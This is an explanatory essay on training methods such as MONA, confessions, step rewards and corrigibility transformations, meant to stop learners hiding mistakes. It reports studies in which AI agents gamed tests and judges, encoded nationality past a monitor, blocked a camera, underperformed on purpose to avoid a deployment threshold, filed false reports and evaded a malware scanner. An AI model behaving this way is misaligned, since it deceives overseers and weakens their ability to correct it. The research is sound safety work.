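MONA can prevent tricks that the evaluator hasn't anticipated. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that discovers it can make money by emailing malicious software, while a scanner checks its outgoing code. Ordinary training against the scanner might teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns nothing extra, because even an evaluator who has never thought about compression would see it as no more useful than leaving the code alone.

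The paper's main theorem is about what an agent has an incentive to control, meaning anything it could score higher by controlling directly. An agent in ordinary training has this incentive for every later state and rating, while a MONA agent has it only for the immediate result of its action and the score for that action. A MONA agent can still gain by making its current action look better than it is.

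MONA therefore doesn't prevent a trick that fits into one step. If the evaluator rates the last action by looking only at the finished room, turning the rug to hide the stain still gets a 9. The evaluator has to see the action, at least in spot checks, and the steps have to be small enough to judge. If "clean the room" counts as a single step, the robot can close the door and cover the stain in that step and get credit for both.

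The theorem also does not rule out deception over several actions, where each action looks good to the evaluator but the whole sequence deceives them. A model might also bring habits from earlier training that MONA gives it no incentive to develop.

### Three tests against ordinary training

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In each comparison, both agents got their scores from the same source and differed only in the credit they received for later scores.

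| Task | Trick that takes several steps | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program that passes them | Write correct but easy tests | High scores, poor programs | Lower scores, better programs |
| Summarise a loan application, then decide on it | Hide the applicant's nationality in the summary | Decisions depend on nationality | Decisions don't depend on nationality |
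| Push a box into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera and push in two boxes | Blocks the camera | Pushes in one box |

In the programming task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for each problem and then a program to solve it. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. One problem was to decide whether a triangle is isosceles. An agent could write ten correct tests that all use isosceles triangles, then a program that always answers yes and passes them all. The agent trained in the ordinary way learned tricks like this, and its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA agent also tried such tricks during training but didn't come to use them regularly.

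Gemini was already good at these problems, so the researchers told it to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training. They think this subtly affected what the model explored and learned.

In the loan task, the agent rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality and then based its decision only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in that text. In these artificial applications, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

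The agent given ordinary training rarely triggered the monitor, yet made better decisions than it could have made without knowing the applicant's nationality. It conveyed the nationality through the tone of its summaries. For an applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote a favourable summary when the applicant was Welsh, but emphasised how little money was left over when the applicant was English and otherwise identical. Changing only the nationalities made this agent's decisions much worse but did not affect the MONA agent's.

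The camera task uses a small grid. The agent earns 1 point for putting a box in the hole and loses 0.01 points on each step that doesn't put a box in. The camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the training took into account, and found that looking further ahead made blocking more likely. When they made the approval scores less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well. Even when the scores were very inaccurate, with some settings the agent still did the task well without blocking the camera.

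Most studies of hidden mistakes lack controlled comparisons like these, which show that the way training assigns credit can cause the hiding. But the researchers designed all three tasks to reward a trick, and the two that used language models had only two steps.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the camera result using data the MONA team had released. In a version that trained a neural network, ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes and did the task properly in 7.7%. MONA never blocked the camera and did the task properly in 99.9%. The check confirms the published figures but doesn't independently repeat the full experiment.

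Those approval scores came from a perfect judge, which real tasks don't have. Heath replaced it with two small learned models, one that predicted proper behaviour and one that predicted cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the score. The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and points out that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to cheat. The result doesn't show whether learned approval is safe or merely too weak to teach the agent anything. Training one model to predict cheating also removes part of MONA's appeal, because somebody first has to identify the cheat.

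### Keeping results out of the approval

An evaluator who wants to base approval on evidence instead of a guess might score closing the door by having a fixed copy of the robot finish the job over many trials and checking the ratings. If rooms averaged 9 with the door closed and 6 with it open, closing the door would earn 3 points of approval. That would outweigh its penalty, so the robot would again have a reason to close the door.

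Farquhar and colleagues saw this happen in the loan task. They based approval of each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the copy responded to it.

They rank the ways of producing approval by how much each depends on results. In the safest, the evaluator asks whether the action would help if the evaluator had to finish the task, which rules out anything the evaluator couldn't do. They usually recommend asking how useful the action looks assuming the agent will carry on, since judging a plan is easier than carrying it out. A research team or a prediction market could judge more sophisticated plans, but might not share the evaluator's aims. For example, traders who spotted the hidden nationality could bet on a high score. In the method that depends most on results, the evaluator lets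 the agent finish the real task and scores the action by the outcome, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Telling evaluators the outcome before they rated the chatbot did make it more honest in the television-shopping experiment. But that chatbot was making a single piece of advice look good, and it couldn't influence the facts that exposed the trick. The door trick changes the evidence on which the later rating depends. For very capable systems, Farquhar and colleagues think it will be safer to judge actions in advance and deal with misleading single steps by other means.

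### A forerunner

An action can also corrupt its own rating. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a button that increases the agent's score. Suppose the evaluator rates working at 1 and pressing the button at 0, but pressing it adds 10 to the next rating to arrive. The press then receives a 10, so ordinary training teaches the agent to press the button, even if later ratings don't count.

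Under decoupled approval, the agent picks two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks for a rating of the other, and training adjusts only the rated action. If the agent chooses to work half the time and to press the button half the time, the button adds an average of 5 points to the rating of either action. Working then averages 6 points and pressing the button averages 5, so the agent learns to work.

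The proof holds only if the button adds the same amount to every action's rating. A device that raised only the ratings for pressing buttons would defeat the method. In experiments in a simulated 3D world, standard agents tampered with their ratings, while decoupled agents did the task well without tampering. The approval came from a program that had information about which actions were good.

### Right answers and right working

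Meanwhile, researchers had been testing step labels in mathematics, mostly to get better solutions. In the 2022 experiment with grade-school problems, Uesato and colleagues separately counted wrong answers and right answers that had a mistake in the working. The table shows four of their systems, which all used a reward model to choose among 96 attempts at each problem.

| Training | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty working |
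|---|---|---|
| Checked final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then a reward model trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Human-written solutions, then a reward model trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |

Uesato and colleagues found that checking final answers produced almost as many right answers as more expensive methods, but far more of those answers came from faulty working. Yet the system with the least faulty working used no step labels from annotators, although it had learned from human-written solutions. The reward model trained on final-answer labels matched the step labels more closely than it matched the final-answer labels themselves. The researchers warn that this last result may be specific to the dataset.

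The figures for faulty working are rough. For example, the 12.4% would be 2.1% if a mistake counted only when both annotators saw it, and 22.8% if one annotator were enough. The gap between 3.8% and 3.4% is therefore too small to be meaningful.

The system with step labels also treated each step as its own episode. It generated 96 possible next steps, kept the one with the best score and continued from there, so a step got no credit for what followed. Many later methods that use step labels don't do this.

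In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people check every step of a model's solutions and used the labels to train a verifier, a model that estimates whether a solution is correct. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over a verifier trained on final answers at about 8%, and estimates that achieving it otherwise would have taken about eight times as much computing power for training. Step labels can therefore improve the answers as well as the working. But the verifier only assessed solutions that another model had written, so the comparison doesn't show how a model would behave if it were trained to score well with the verifier.

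### Step scores in 2025 and 2026

Human labels for every step are expensive, so many researchers now produce step scores automatically. A common method is to have a model complete a half-finished solution many times and count how often the answer is right. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* also covers methods that infer a score for each turn of a conversation from the final result. Others use both step scores and final results. Reward-SQL, for example, trains models to write database queries using step scores and a pass-or-fail mark for the finished query.

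A model can learn from these methods which steps lead to right answers, but most of them offer little protection against hidden mistakes. Scores based on results would reward closing the door for the same reason the fixed copy of the robot did. If training still adds up the scores, an early step can earn credit by distorting a later one.

Step scores also give a learner more to exploit. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that every extra component of the reward adds a new way to cheat, and that reward hacking has spread from models' final answers to their reasoning. Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can also teach it to leave things out.

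The problem also occurs outside text. A robot trained in 2025 to wipe a surface either finished early or kept wiping to collect the reward given for each step. In a made-up example where each wipe earns 0.1 points and finishing earns 1, a robot that adds up its scores gets a higher total by wiping 20 more times before it finishes. If each wipe instead loses 0.1 points and the evaluator can't see the last patch of dirt, the robot gets a higher total by stopping before it reaches that patch.

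Removing credit for later scores stops the endless wiping in this example, because finishing now earns 1 and another wipe earns only 0.1. It doesn't stop the robot from finishing too early, because in that case finishing earns a reward and wiping earns a penalty. To prevent that, the evaluator has to notice the dirt.

Another remedy is to score each step by how much it improves the chance of success, instead of by how high that chance is. Scoring the chance itself would let a robot with a 90% chance of success collect 0.9 points for every step it stood still, whereas scoring improvement would give it nothing for those steps. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that adding up improvement scores leaves the best behaviour unchanged, where improvement is measured against how well some fixed way of acting would do on average. Adding up scores for the chance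 itself can make a worse behaviour look best.

### A theorem in favour of outcomes

The same paper casts doubt on whether step labels are worth collecting. Its main theorem is that learning from total scores is no harder statistically than learning from step scores, "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon is the number of steps.

The idea is to work out the step scores from the totals. Suppose that sweeping and then scrubbing earns 8 points in total, sweeping and then mopping earns 5, and scrubbing without sweeping earns 6. Scrubbing must be worth 3 more than mopping, and sweeping must be worth 2 more than not sweeping. With more data, a computer can look for the step scores $\hat r$ that best fit the totals. The theorem limits the error in the value that these scores give to a new way of behaving, $\pi$:

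$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $J$ is the true average value, $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of episodes in the data, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of scoring rules under consideration, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. $C$ is large if the new behaviour often does things that are rare in the data. Surprisingly, $C$ compares individual actions in individual situations rather than whole episodes. If it compared whole episodes, it could grow exponentially with the length of the task.

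A polynomial factor can still be large. All else being equal, a task with ten times as many steps requires a thousand times as many episodes for the same guarantee. The theorem also assumes that suitable data already exist. For learners that gather data as they go, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the gap between outcome feedback and step feedback can be exponential.

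The theorem doesn't cover concealment, because Jia and colleagues assume that the total at the end of each episode is the true one. An evaluator who can't see into the room gives totals based only on what is visible. Episodes total 8 with the door closed and 6 with it open, so the fitted scores will make closing the door worth 2 points more than leaving it open. More data will make that estimate more precise, and the robot will learn to close the door more reliably. The theorem is a good reason not to buy step labels if the totals are trustworthy and the only difficulty is working out which steps helped.

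### What the evaluator doesn't understand

Judging actions in advance limits how capable the robot can become. Suppose the stain is candle wax, and the robot could discover that wax flakes off easily after a few hours in the freezer. An evaluator who doesn't know this sees the robot carrying the rug to the kitchen and takes off a point. The robot then learns to keep scrubbing, whereas it would have learned a good method from feedback on the finished rug.

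The usual example is move 37 of the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. But the rules of Go settle who has won, so a strange move that leads to victory is good. When the ratings may be wrong, a strange plan with a high rating might be brilliant or might have fooled the evaluator, who may be unable to tell which.

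Ought acknowledged in 2022 that training a whole system on its results can almost always improve any single measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained that way had already replaced ones designed part by part. Ought argued for judging the process on tasks where the measure is missing or easy to game, and for dividing those tasks into steps that make sense by themselves. Someone deciding whether to take iron supplements could search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest. A person can judge each step without waiting to see whether the supplements work.

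Ought expected strong pressure to abandon this approach, because a company can start with understandable pieces and then adjust all of them to raise one overall score. After that, nobody can interpret a piece by itself. Ought hoped people would know how to build process-based systems well enough to switch to them for the most important uses once the dangers became clear.

Byrnes agrees that judging proposals in advance, without credit for what follows, stops training from rewarding an AI system for gaining power in the real world. But Byrnes expects a system trained this way to be so much less capable that it might not achieve anything significant.

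The argument starts with the system's odd position. Even an employee who doesn't care about a project knows that the recipient of an email may reply and that a performance review is two months away. An AI system trained this way has no such concerns. Byrnes compares it to someone who believes, whenever they write an email, that the world will end just before they press "send" and that their boss will judge the email at the gates of heaven.

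Such a system pursues the project only insofar as the evaluator favours actions that help it. Suppose it is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask a bolt supplier about the temperature used to treat the steel. Even if this is exactly the right question, the evaluator would need to know a great deal about the design to see why. They would have to pick it out from a thousand or a million similar questions that wouldn't help, not just confirm that it is sensible. Byrnes thinks an evaluator who knew that much would have repeated much of the project. The same difficulty affects any action meant to find something out.

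Farquhar and colleagues offer a partial reply. They prove that if approval measures how well an expert would do after each action, a MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, because at every step it can choose an action that improves on the expert's own choice. If approval measures how well the best possible agent would do, a MONA agent finds the best behaviour. But these results measure success by the scores themselves, and they assume an evaluator who can accurately estimate the expert's prospects after any action. Byrnes doubts that a real evaluator could do that for an aeroplane.

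The size of this drawback therefore depends on how much an evaluator must know to judge one step. It may be small for a robot cleaning a room, since anyone can see that fetching a stain remover makes sense and closing the door doesn't. It is probably greatest in research and engineering, where unfamiliar methods are often valuable. For some of that work, ordinary training is less risky because the results can be checked reliably, as when a computer checks a mathematical proof.

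As a middle option, developers can let training count results from the next few steps and rely on approval for everything after that. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who couldn't tolerate even rare disguised failures and didn't trust their monitors to catch them all.

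Byrnes also raises an objection that better evaluators wouldn't remove. Evaluators score an action partly by what they expect to happen, so a system that cares about what really happens will often score well. Training could therefore produce a system with long-term aims, even though evaluators never rewarded it for a later result. It might act on those aims in a situation unlike any in its training, when a correction would come too late.

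Byrnes returned to Christiano's proposal in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). Byrnes rejects the training methods that Christiano later proposed for building such agents, but argues that pride makes people behave somewhat like them. A person who admires someone honest, and takes pride in being honest too, won't usually try to win that person's approval with a lie. As soon as the plan comes to mind, they imagine the person they admire objecting to it, even if the real person would never find out. Byrnes offers this as evidence that approval can guide a capable mind without encouraging it to deceive, but has no plan for building an AI system that works this way. The system would need a learned stand-in for the evaluator, which might be wrong or might not understand the system's more advanced ideas.

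An agent can recover some of the lost ability by explaining itself. Before it picks up the rug, the robot could tell the evaluator that frozen wax flakes off. Farquhar and colleagues allow such explanations, but warn that they make it easier to win approval for a single bad action. Byrnes expects them to turn gradually into manipulation wherever evaluators can't check them. The evaluator can easily check the robot's claim by dripping some wax on an old cloth and leaving it in the freezer overnight. If the wax flakes off, the evaluator can approve of the method from then on.

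## Rewarding a learner for pointing out its possible mistakes

A robot that tells the evaluator about frozen wax is arguing for its own plan, so it gains if the evaluator believes it. But flagging a possible mistake usually works against the robot, because it draws attention to a fault that might have gone unnoticed. Flags are rewarded because a learner should report anything it may have done wrong, including things the evaluator would never have found. It should do this even when unsure, since a robot that reports only the scratches it is certain about will leave out many others.

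### The servant who reports a candle

Harms illustrated the principle in 2024 with short stories about Cora, a household servant, and her employer, Prince. Cora finds a candle burning safely in an empty room. If she blows it out and Prince wanted it lit, he can light it again. If she leaves it burning and he had forgotten about it, he can't get the wax back. She blows it out, which is probably the right choice, but tells him in case he had a reason for lighting it that can't wait.

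In another story, Prince asks Cora to "make the house look nice". She has a guess about what he means but doesn't trust her taste, so she asks him. She stops when more questions would break his earlier instruction not to bother him so much. Then she starts with changes he can undo, such as putting rubbish in a bin instead of burning it.

While cleaning, Cora throws away a crumpled sheet of paper from Prince's desk. An hour later he shows her the paper, looking angry, and asks whether she threw away his notes. She says she did, adds that she now thinks it was a mistake, and offers to explain her reasoning if that would help him correct her. He also asks whether she crumpled the paper, and she truthfully says no, though a servant who had only learned to accept blame might have said yes. Cora couldn't have flagged the mistake earlier because she hadn't recognised it as one, but Prince was able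 to get his notes back because she had put them in the bin.

Harms calls Cora corrigible because she treats herself as a tool that may have flaws and concentrates on giving Prince the power to fix them. She therefore flags possible mistakes, since people can't correct a mistake they don't know about. When a factory she built for Prince accumulates toxic waste, she tells him, explains the options and leaves the decision to him, even though she suspects he will order her to ignore it.

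Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017) describes a different way to get the same behaviour. An agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences will keep the overseer informed, because people prefer to be informed. The agent doesn't need a detailed model of the person to do this. If it is considering an action because the action would mislead someone, it can easily predict that they would object. Christiano also expects such agents to improve, because even an agent that is slightly wrong about its overseer's wishes can tell that the overseer would want the errors fixed. The essay calls this a broad basin of attraction, meaning that agents that start with somewhat different errors would all tend towards the same good behaviour.

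Harms uses the same image, but wants corrigibility to be the agent's only goal, because an agent that also wants to make paperclips has to trade one goal against the other. In the training that Harms sketches, developers score a model on how closely it matches examples of corrigible behaviour. They then put it in unfamiliar situations, look for lapses and train on those too. An evaluator would judge whether an action helped the person in charge to find and fix mistakes, which can differ from whether it pleased them. Evaluators might disagree, and Harms has proposed testing this by asking people what a perfectly corrigible agent would do in various situations and comparing their answers. The stories describe the behaviour Harms wants, but Harms says they don't explain how to produce it.

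### The price of a flag

Cora flags her mistakes because she wants people to correct her. A learner shaped by ratings will flag its mistakes only if doing so is rated at least as well as hiding them. With the 10-point penalty for hiding that the evaluator sees, the robot whose scrubbing has just failed now earns an average of $9 - 19p$ by covering the stain, where $p$ is the share of episodes watched. A flagged failure has to earn at least this much, but less than a real success, which averages $9 + p$ because a clean rug gets 9 when nobody is watching and 10 when somebody is.

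| Share of episodes watched | Average for hiding a failure | Average for a real success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 9 |
| 10% | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 9.3 |
| 37% | 2.0 | 9.4 |

Without spot checks, flagging a possible mistake has to earn as much reward as a success. At a spot-check rate of 37%, the robot would stop covering its failures anyway, and a flag needs no bonus because a stain left in view already gets a 2.

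If the reward for reporting a mistake is too low, the robot stays silent. When evaluators watch only 10% of episodes, a robot that would get a reward of 5 for reporting its mistake does better by turning the rug to hide it.

If the price is too high, the robot becomes careless. Suppose scrubbing costs it 2 points in time and power, and a flagged stain earns the same amount $f$ whether or not the robot tried to remove it. Scrubbing has a 60% chance of turning a flagged stain into a success, so it is worthwhile only if

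$$0.6\,(9 + p - f) > 2$$

When the evaluator watches 30% of episodes, any reward between 3.3 and about 6 for reporting a failure gets the robot both to scrub and to report its failures. When the evaluator watches 10%, the reward would have to be at least 7.1 to stop the robot from hiding failures and below about 5.8 to stop it from being lazy, so no reward works. A suitable reward exists only when the evaluator watches more than about 17% of episodes.

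Rewarding the robot more for flagging a possible mistake than for succeeding is worse still. If a reported stain earned 9.5, the robot would score highest by spilling something on a clean rug and reporting it. Small bonuses can have the same effect. If the robot loses 1 point for a scratch and earns 2 for reporting it, it gains a net point for every scratch it makes and reports.

The right reward for flagging a mistake also changes once flagging works, because an evaluator who no longer suspects clean-looking rooms will rate them 10. Hiding a mistake then earns $10 - 20p$, where $p$ is the fraction of episodes the evaluator watches. This is 8 if the evaluator watches 10% of episodes and 4 if the evaluator watches 30%. At 10%, an evaluator who set the reward for flagging at 7.1 and then became more trusting would give robots a reason to start hiding mistakes again.

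Scoring guides for coding agents already include rough rewards for disclosing possible mistakes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) includes a guide under which graders should be lenient if an agent made a reasonable attempt, stated which checks it did and didn't run, and didn't claim to have solved everything. On its scale for honesty about limitations, an agent gets 4 points for volunteering them and 0 for pretending to understand something it can't handle.

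### How many flags an evaluator can use

Someone has to check each flag. If checking a possible scratch takes time worth half a point, and treating a real scratch early saves 3 points, the flag is worth raising only when the chance of a scratch is above about 17%. Rewarding a robot for every flag gives it no reason to hold back the less likely ones. If it raises 50 flags in an evening, only one of them serious, and the evaluator has time to read 10 at random, there is an 80% chance that the serious one goes unread.

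Harms deals with this with a story in which Prince complains that Cora keeps bothering him with trivial things like the candle. She worries that if she went quiet, he would know too little to correct her, so she asks for a few minutes to find out how much he wants to hear. They agree on when she should find him at once, when she should wait for a natural moment, and when she should only write in her journal, which she keeps easy to search. They also set a date to review the arrangement. The journal is a good model for minor flags because an entry doesn't take the evaluator's attention until they choose to read it.

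Cora also filters what she reports. She discovers that rice flour can treat stomach ulcers and writes it in her journal, but doesn't tell Prince because it seems to have little to do with his ability to correct her. When Prince finds the entry, he has to tell her to make an exception for matters of great humanitarian interest. Harms counts this among the drawbacks of corrigibility. A learner that flags only what it considers relevant can leave out things the evaluator badly wants to know.

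Reports of minor faults can also draw attention away from serious ones. A robot that has hidden a stain could report a crooked cushion and a smudge on the window, and the evaluator might take this as a sign of honesty and stop checking. Rewarding the robot for the number of faults it reports encourages this. The evaluator could instead compare the report with a spot check and lower the reward according to the worst fault left out, so that reporting many minor faults would not make up for hiding the stain.

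Some flags are false. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed to four traits that nobody had trained it to have, including inventing citations and promoting itself, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. A few of these confessions may have been accurate, since ordinary models do sometimes invent citations. But the difference between the models suggests that before relying on a learner's flags, an evaluator should find out how readily it confesses to things it hasn't done.

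### Confessions with their own reward

Deciding how much to reward a flag is difficult because a single rating has to encourage both good cleaning and honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that rewarded task performance and honesty separately. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking had answered a user, it received a further message requesting a confession. The model had to list every instruction the answer should have followed, including implicit ones, assess whether it had followed each, and mention any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scored the confession only for honesty. This score did not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that had cheated kept that reward and earned more by admitting the cheating.

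Suppose the robot earns 1 point for an honest confession. If it hides the stain unobserved, it gets 9 + 1 = 10 for admitting it and 9 for denying it. If it leaves the stain in view and says so, it gets 2 + 1 = 3. The robot will confess, but it will keep hiding stains. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it.

A model could also try to deceive the judge of its confession. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that telling the truth is usually easier. In its example, a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick is the better choice for the answer. But in the confession, the model can show exactly how the trick worked, and the judge has only one claim to check. Even if a lie would fool this judge half the time, honesty earns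 more reward as long as the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time.

OpenAI tested this by using a weak model to judge both answers and confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences that were the wrong length. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting wrong answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted to nearly all of its failures. The same judge failed on the answers and succeeded on the confessions, which is good evidence that the argument can work in practice. But a sentence's length is easy to check once the model has pointed to it, and many faults are harder to confirm.

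Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of runs. Those runs include ones in which the model behaved well, so the share of bad behaviour that went unconfessed was higher. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of all runs, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of the runs in which it misbehaved.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, the trained model was more likely to say plainly that it had failed instead of saying that it wasn't sure. The results seemed to get worse on a test that tempted the model to underperform by telling it that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of those cases, the model admitted that it had submitted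 wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid the threshold, so an evaluator who read the confession would learn about the errors but not that they were deliberate.

Confession training adjusts the same internal parameters the model uses for its ordinary work, so it could in theory make that work worse. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training an honest persona in a small set of extra parameters, which are switched off while the main model works. The paper also describes an earlier method, Self-Report Fine-Tuning, that trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. Those models were then more likely to admit hidden aims in adversarial tests, which suggests that training a model to admit small mistakes can also lead it to admit much more serious ones.

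### A way to report a problem before cheating

A learner can also report a problem that might otherwise lead it to cheat. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight models programming problems with faulty tests, such as tests that rejected correct programs. Some agents had a tool for reporting problems to an independent authority, and some had a written policy against editing the tests or writing expected answers directly into the program.

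| What the agents had | Episodes with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction not to cheat | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

Agents with both the tool and the policy solved about as many problems as agents with neither. They filed reports in 26.4% of episodes, compared with 16.4% for agents with only the tool. Of the 154 reports from these two groups, 153 correctly identified the fault, and only two came from agents that also cheated.

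The agents had often noticed faults that they didn't mention in their submitted answers. They expressed a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44.3% of all episodes, but in their submitted answers in only 11.8%. Among the 720 episodes with a reporting tool, the fault could be identified from the reasoning and comments in 275, and only from the reports in another 73.

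These agents were reporting somebody else's mistake, which is easier than reporting their own. Gomez didn't train them, so the experiment shows how a reporting channel can help finished models, but not what models would learn from being rewarded for flags. The tool's instructions also included the advice that reporting was "always preferable to gaming the tests", which may explain part of the tool's effect. The experiment included only nine faulty problems. When agents had both the tool and the policy, all the remaining cheating came from two Gemini models, one of which cheated more than usual when it had only one of these measures.

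Rewarding reports could also cause problems when agents compete. Gomez cites a 2026 study by Ye and Steinhardt in which misaligned agents filed false reports to eliminate their competitors. An evaluator therefore has to verify accusations before rewarding them.

*Truthgate* (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, coding tasks that were impossible because one test contradicted the others, and required it to report on its own conduct. The model never hid a failure in 36 runs, though with so few runs the true rate of hidden failures could still be as high as about 8%. In nine of the twelve runs where its instructions didn't forbid editing tests, it changed the contradictory test, declared the task done and said in its report what it had changed. A grader that looked only at the record of its actions would have counted nine false claims of success. Evaluators therefore need the learner's report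 as well as the record to treat open rule-bending differently from concealment.

### Removing the gain from avoiding correction

A learner may hide its mistakes to avoid retraining as well as to get a good rating. If a robot pursues a goal and people retrain it whenever they find a fault, it has a reason to hide its faults, because it would pursue a different goal after retraining. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) shows how to rewrite a goal so that the robot no longer has this reason.

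Suppose the robot expects 10 points by the standards of its current goal if nobody changes that goal. Hiding a fault costs 1 point of effort. If it leaves the fault in view and accepts the correction that follows, it expects only 4. Hudson gives the robot a free option to reject corrections. Its reward for each choice is then the score it would expect if it used that option, whether or not it does, plus a small bonus for accepting corrections. With a bonus of 0.1, the scores are:

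| Choice | Original goal | Rewritten goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the fault in view, reject correction | 10 | 10 |
| Hide the fault, reject correction | 9 | 9 |
| Hide the fault, accept correction | 9 | 9.1 |
| Leave the fault in view, accept correction | 4 | 10.1 |

Because the robot could reject corrections without penalty, it gains nothing by working to hide the fault. The bonus then makes accepting corrections slightly better than rejecting them. As in MONA, the robot gets credit only for its current action, but the predicted score covers the rest of the task, so the robot can still plan ahead.

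Hudson proves that the rewritten goal gives no incentive to avoid corrections, and that it doesn't reduce performance as long as no correction arrives. The proof covers goals that place no value on preventing corrections for its own sake. The performance result also assumes that the robot's goal doesn't affect how the world responds to the robot.

Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds. In one, agents earned points for picking both ripe and unripe fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered a correction. Agents with the rewritten goal behaved most like agents that had never faced corrections. Agents that received a large reward for being corrected also did well overall, but they often ignored ripe fruit beside them and went to pick supervised unripe fruit instead, making mistakes in order to be corrected. A robot might do the same if the reward for flagging a possible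 mistake were too large. The 2026 version of *Corrigibility Transformation* adds tests with language models that wrote code and received the rewritten goal in their instructions. The models accepted shutdown and changes of goal while still doing their work well.

The method doesn't make a robot volunteer information. Unlike turning a rug, keeping quiet about a scratch takes no effort, and the rewritten goal doesn't discourage effortless ways of avoiding correction. Hudson says that the original goal would have to include keeping people informed. The method also preserves that goal's other flaws. A robot whose goal is a high rating for the finished room will still turn the rug to get the 9, even though it no longer has a reason to resist retraining.

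### Mistakes the learner doesn't notice

No reward can make a learner flag a mistake it is unaware of. OpenAI found that almost all failures to confess occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Even Cora, who takes over all of Prince's physical work one errand at a time, doesn't notice that he has stopped exercising until his health and happiness suffer.

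Asking a model about its general tendencies doesn't help much. The models in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) read abstract descriptions of situations and predicted how they would behave. Their direct answers had almost no relation to their actual behaviour (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 is perfect), and they understated how often they would do harm. The correlation rose to 0.22 when they compared two situations, though this may mostly reflect what they know about AI assistants in general. A model may be better at describing work it has just done, since it can look back at the record. An evaluator will therefore probably learn more by asking the robot what happened to the rug than by asking whether it tends to hide things.

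Evaluators also have to check reports of successful work for errors. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can complete its task and still misdescribe what it observed, what its files contain or how its solution works. The paper cites Hasan and Biswas, who recommend tying agents' status reports to the commands the agents ran, their changes to files and checks of the resulting state.

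Another model can look for mistakes that the learner missed. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to critique summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have overlooked. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to critique code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but also reported bugs that didn't exist.

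An evaluator who rewards a critic has to discourage false alarms, but doesn't have to offset any gain from staying silent, because the critic loses nothing by finding a fault in someone else's work. Barak and colleagues' argument about confessions also applies to critics, because checking one alleged fault is easier than searching a whole piece of work. Gomez recently compared self-reports with outside monitoring. Of the concerns that GPT-4o picked out from agents' reasoning and code comments, 85.8% identified the actual fault, compared with 99.4% of the reports that agents filed themselves. But the agents filed far fewer reports, so an evaluator who relied on those alone would have missed most of the faults.

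The AI safety researcher Jeremy Gillen doubts that correcting mistakes as they are discovered will ever fix the most important ones. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Gillen expects this process to fix all the detectable problems quickly and then "run out of fuel". Harms accepts much of this. If developers don't understand why something went wrong, they may add training examples that remove the visible symptom and make the underlying problem harder to see. One of the flaws Harms listed in November 2025 is that the image of a basin hides a critical difficulty in the plan.

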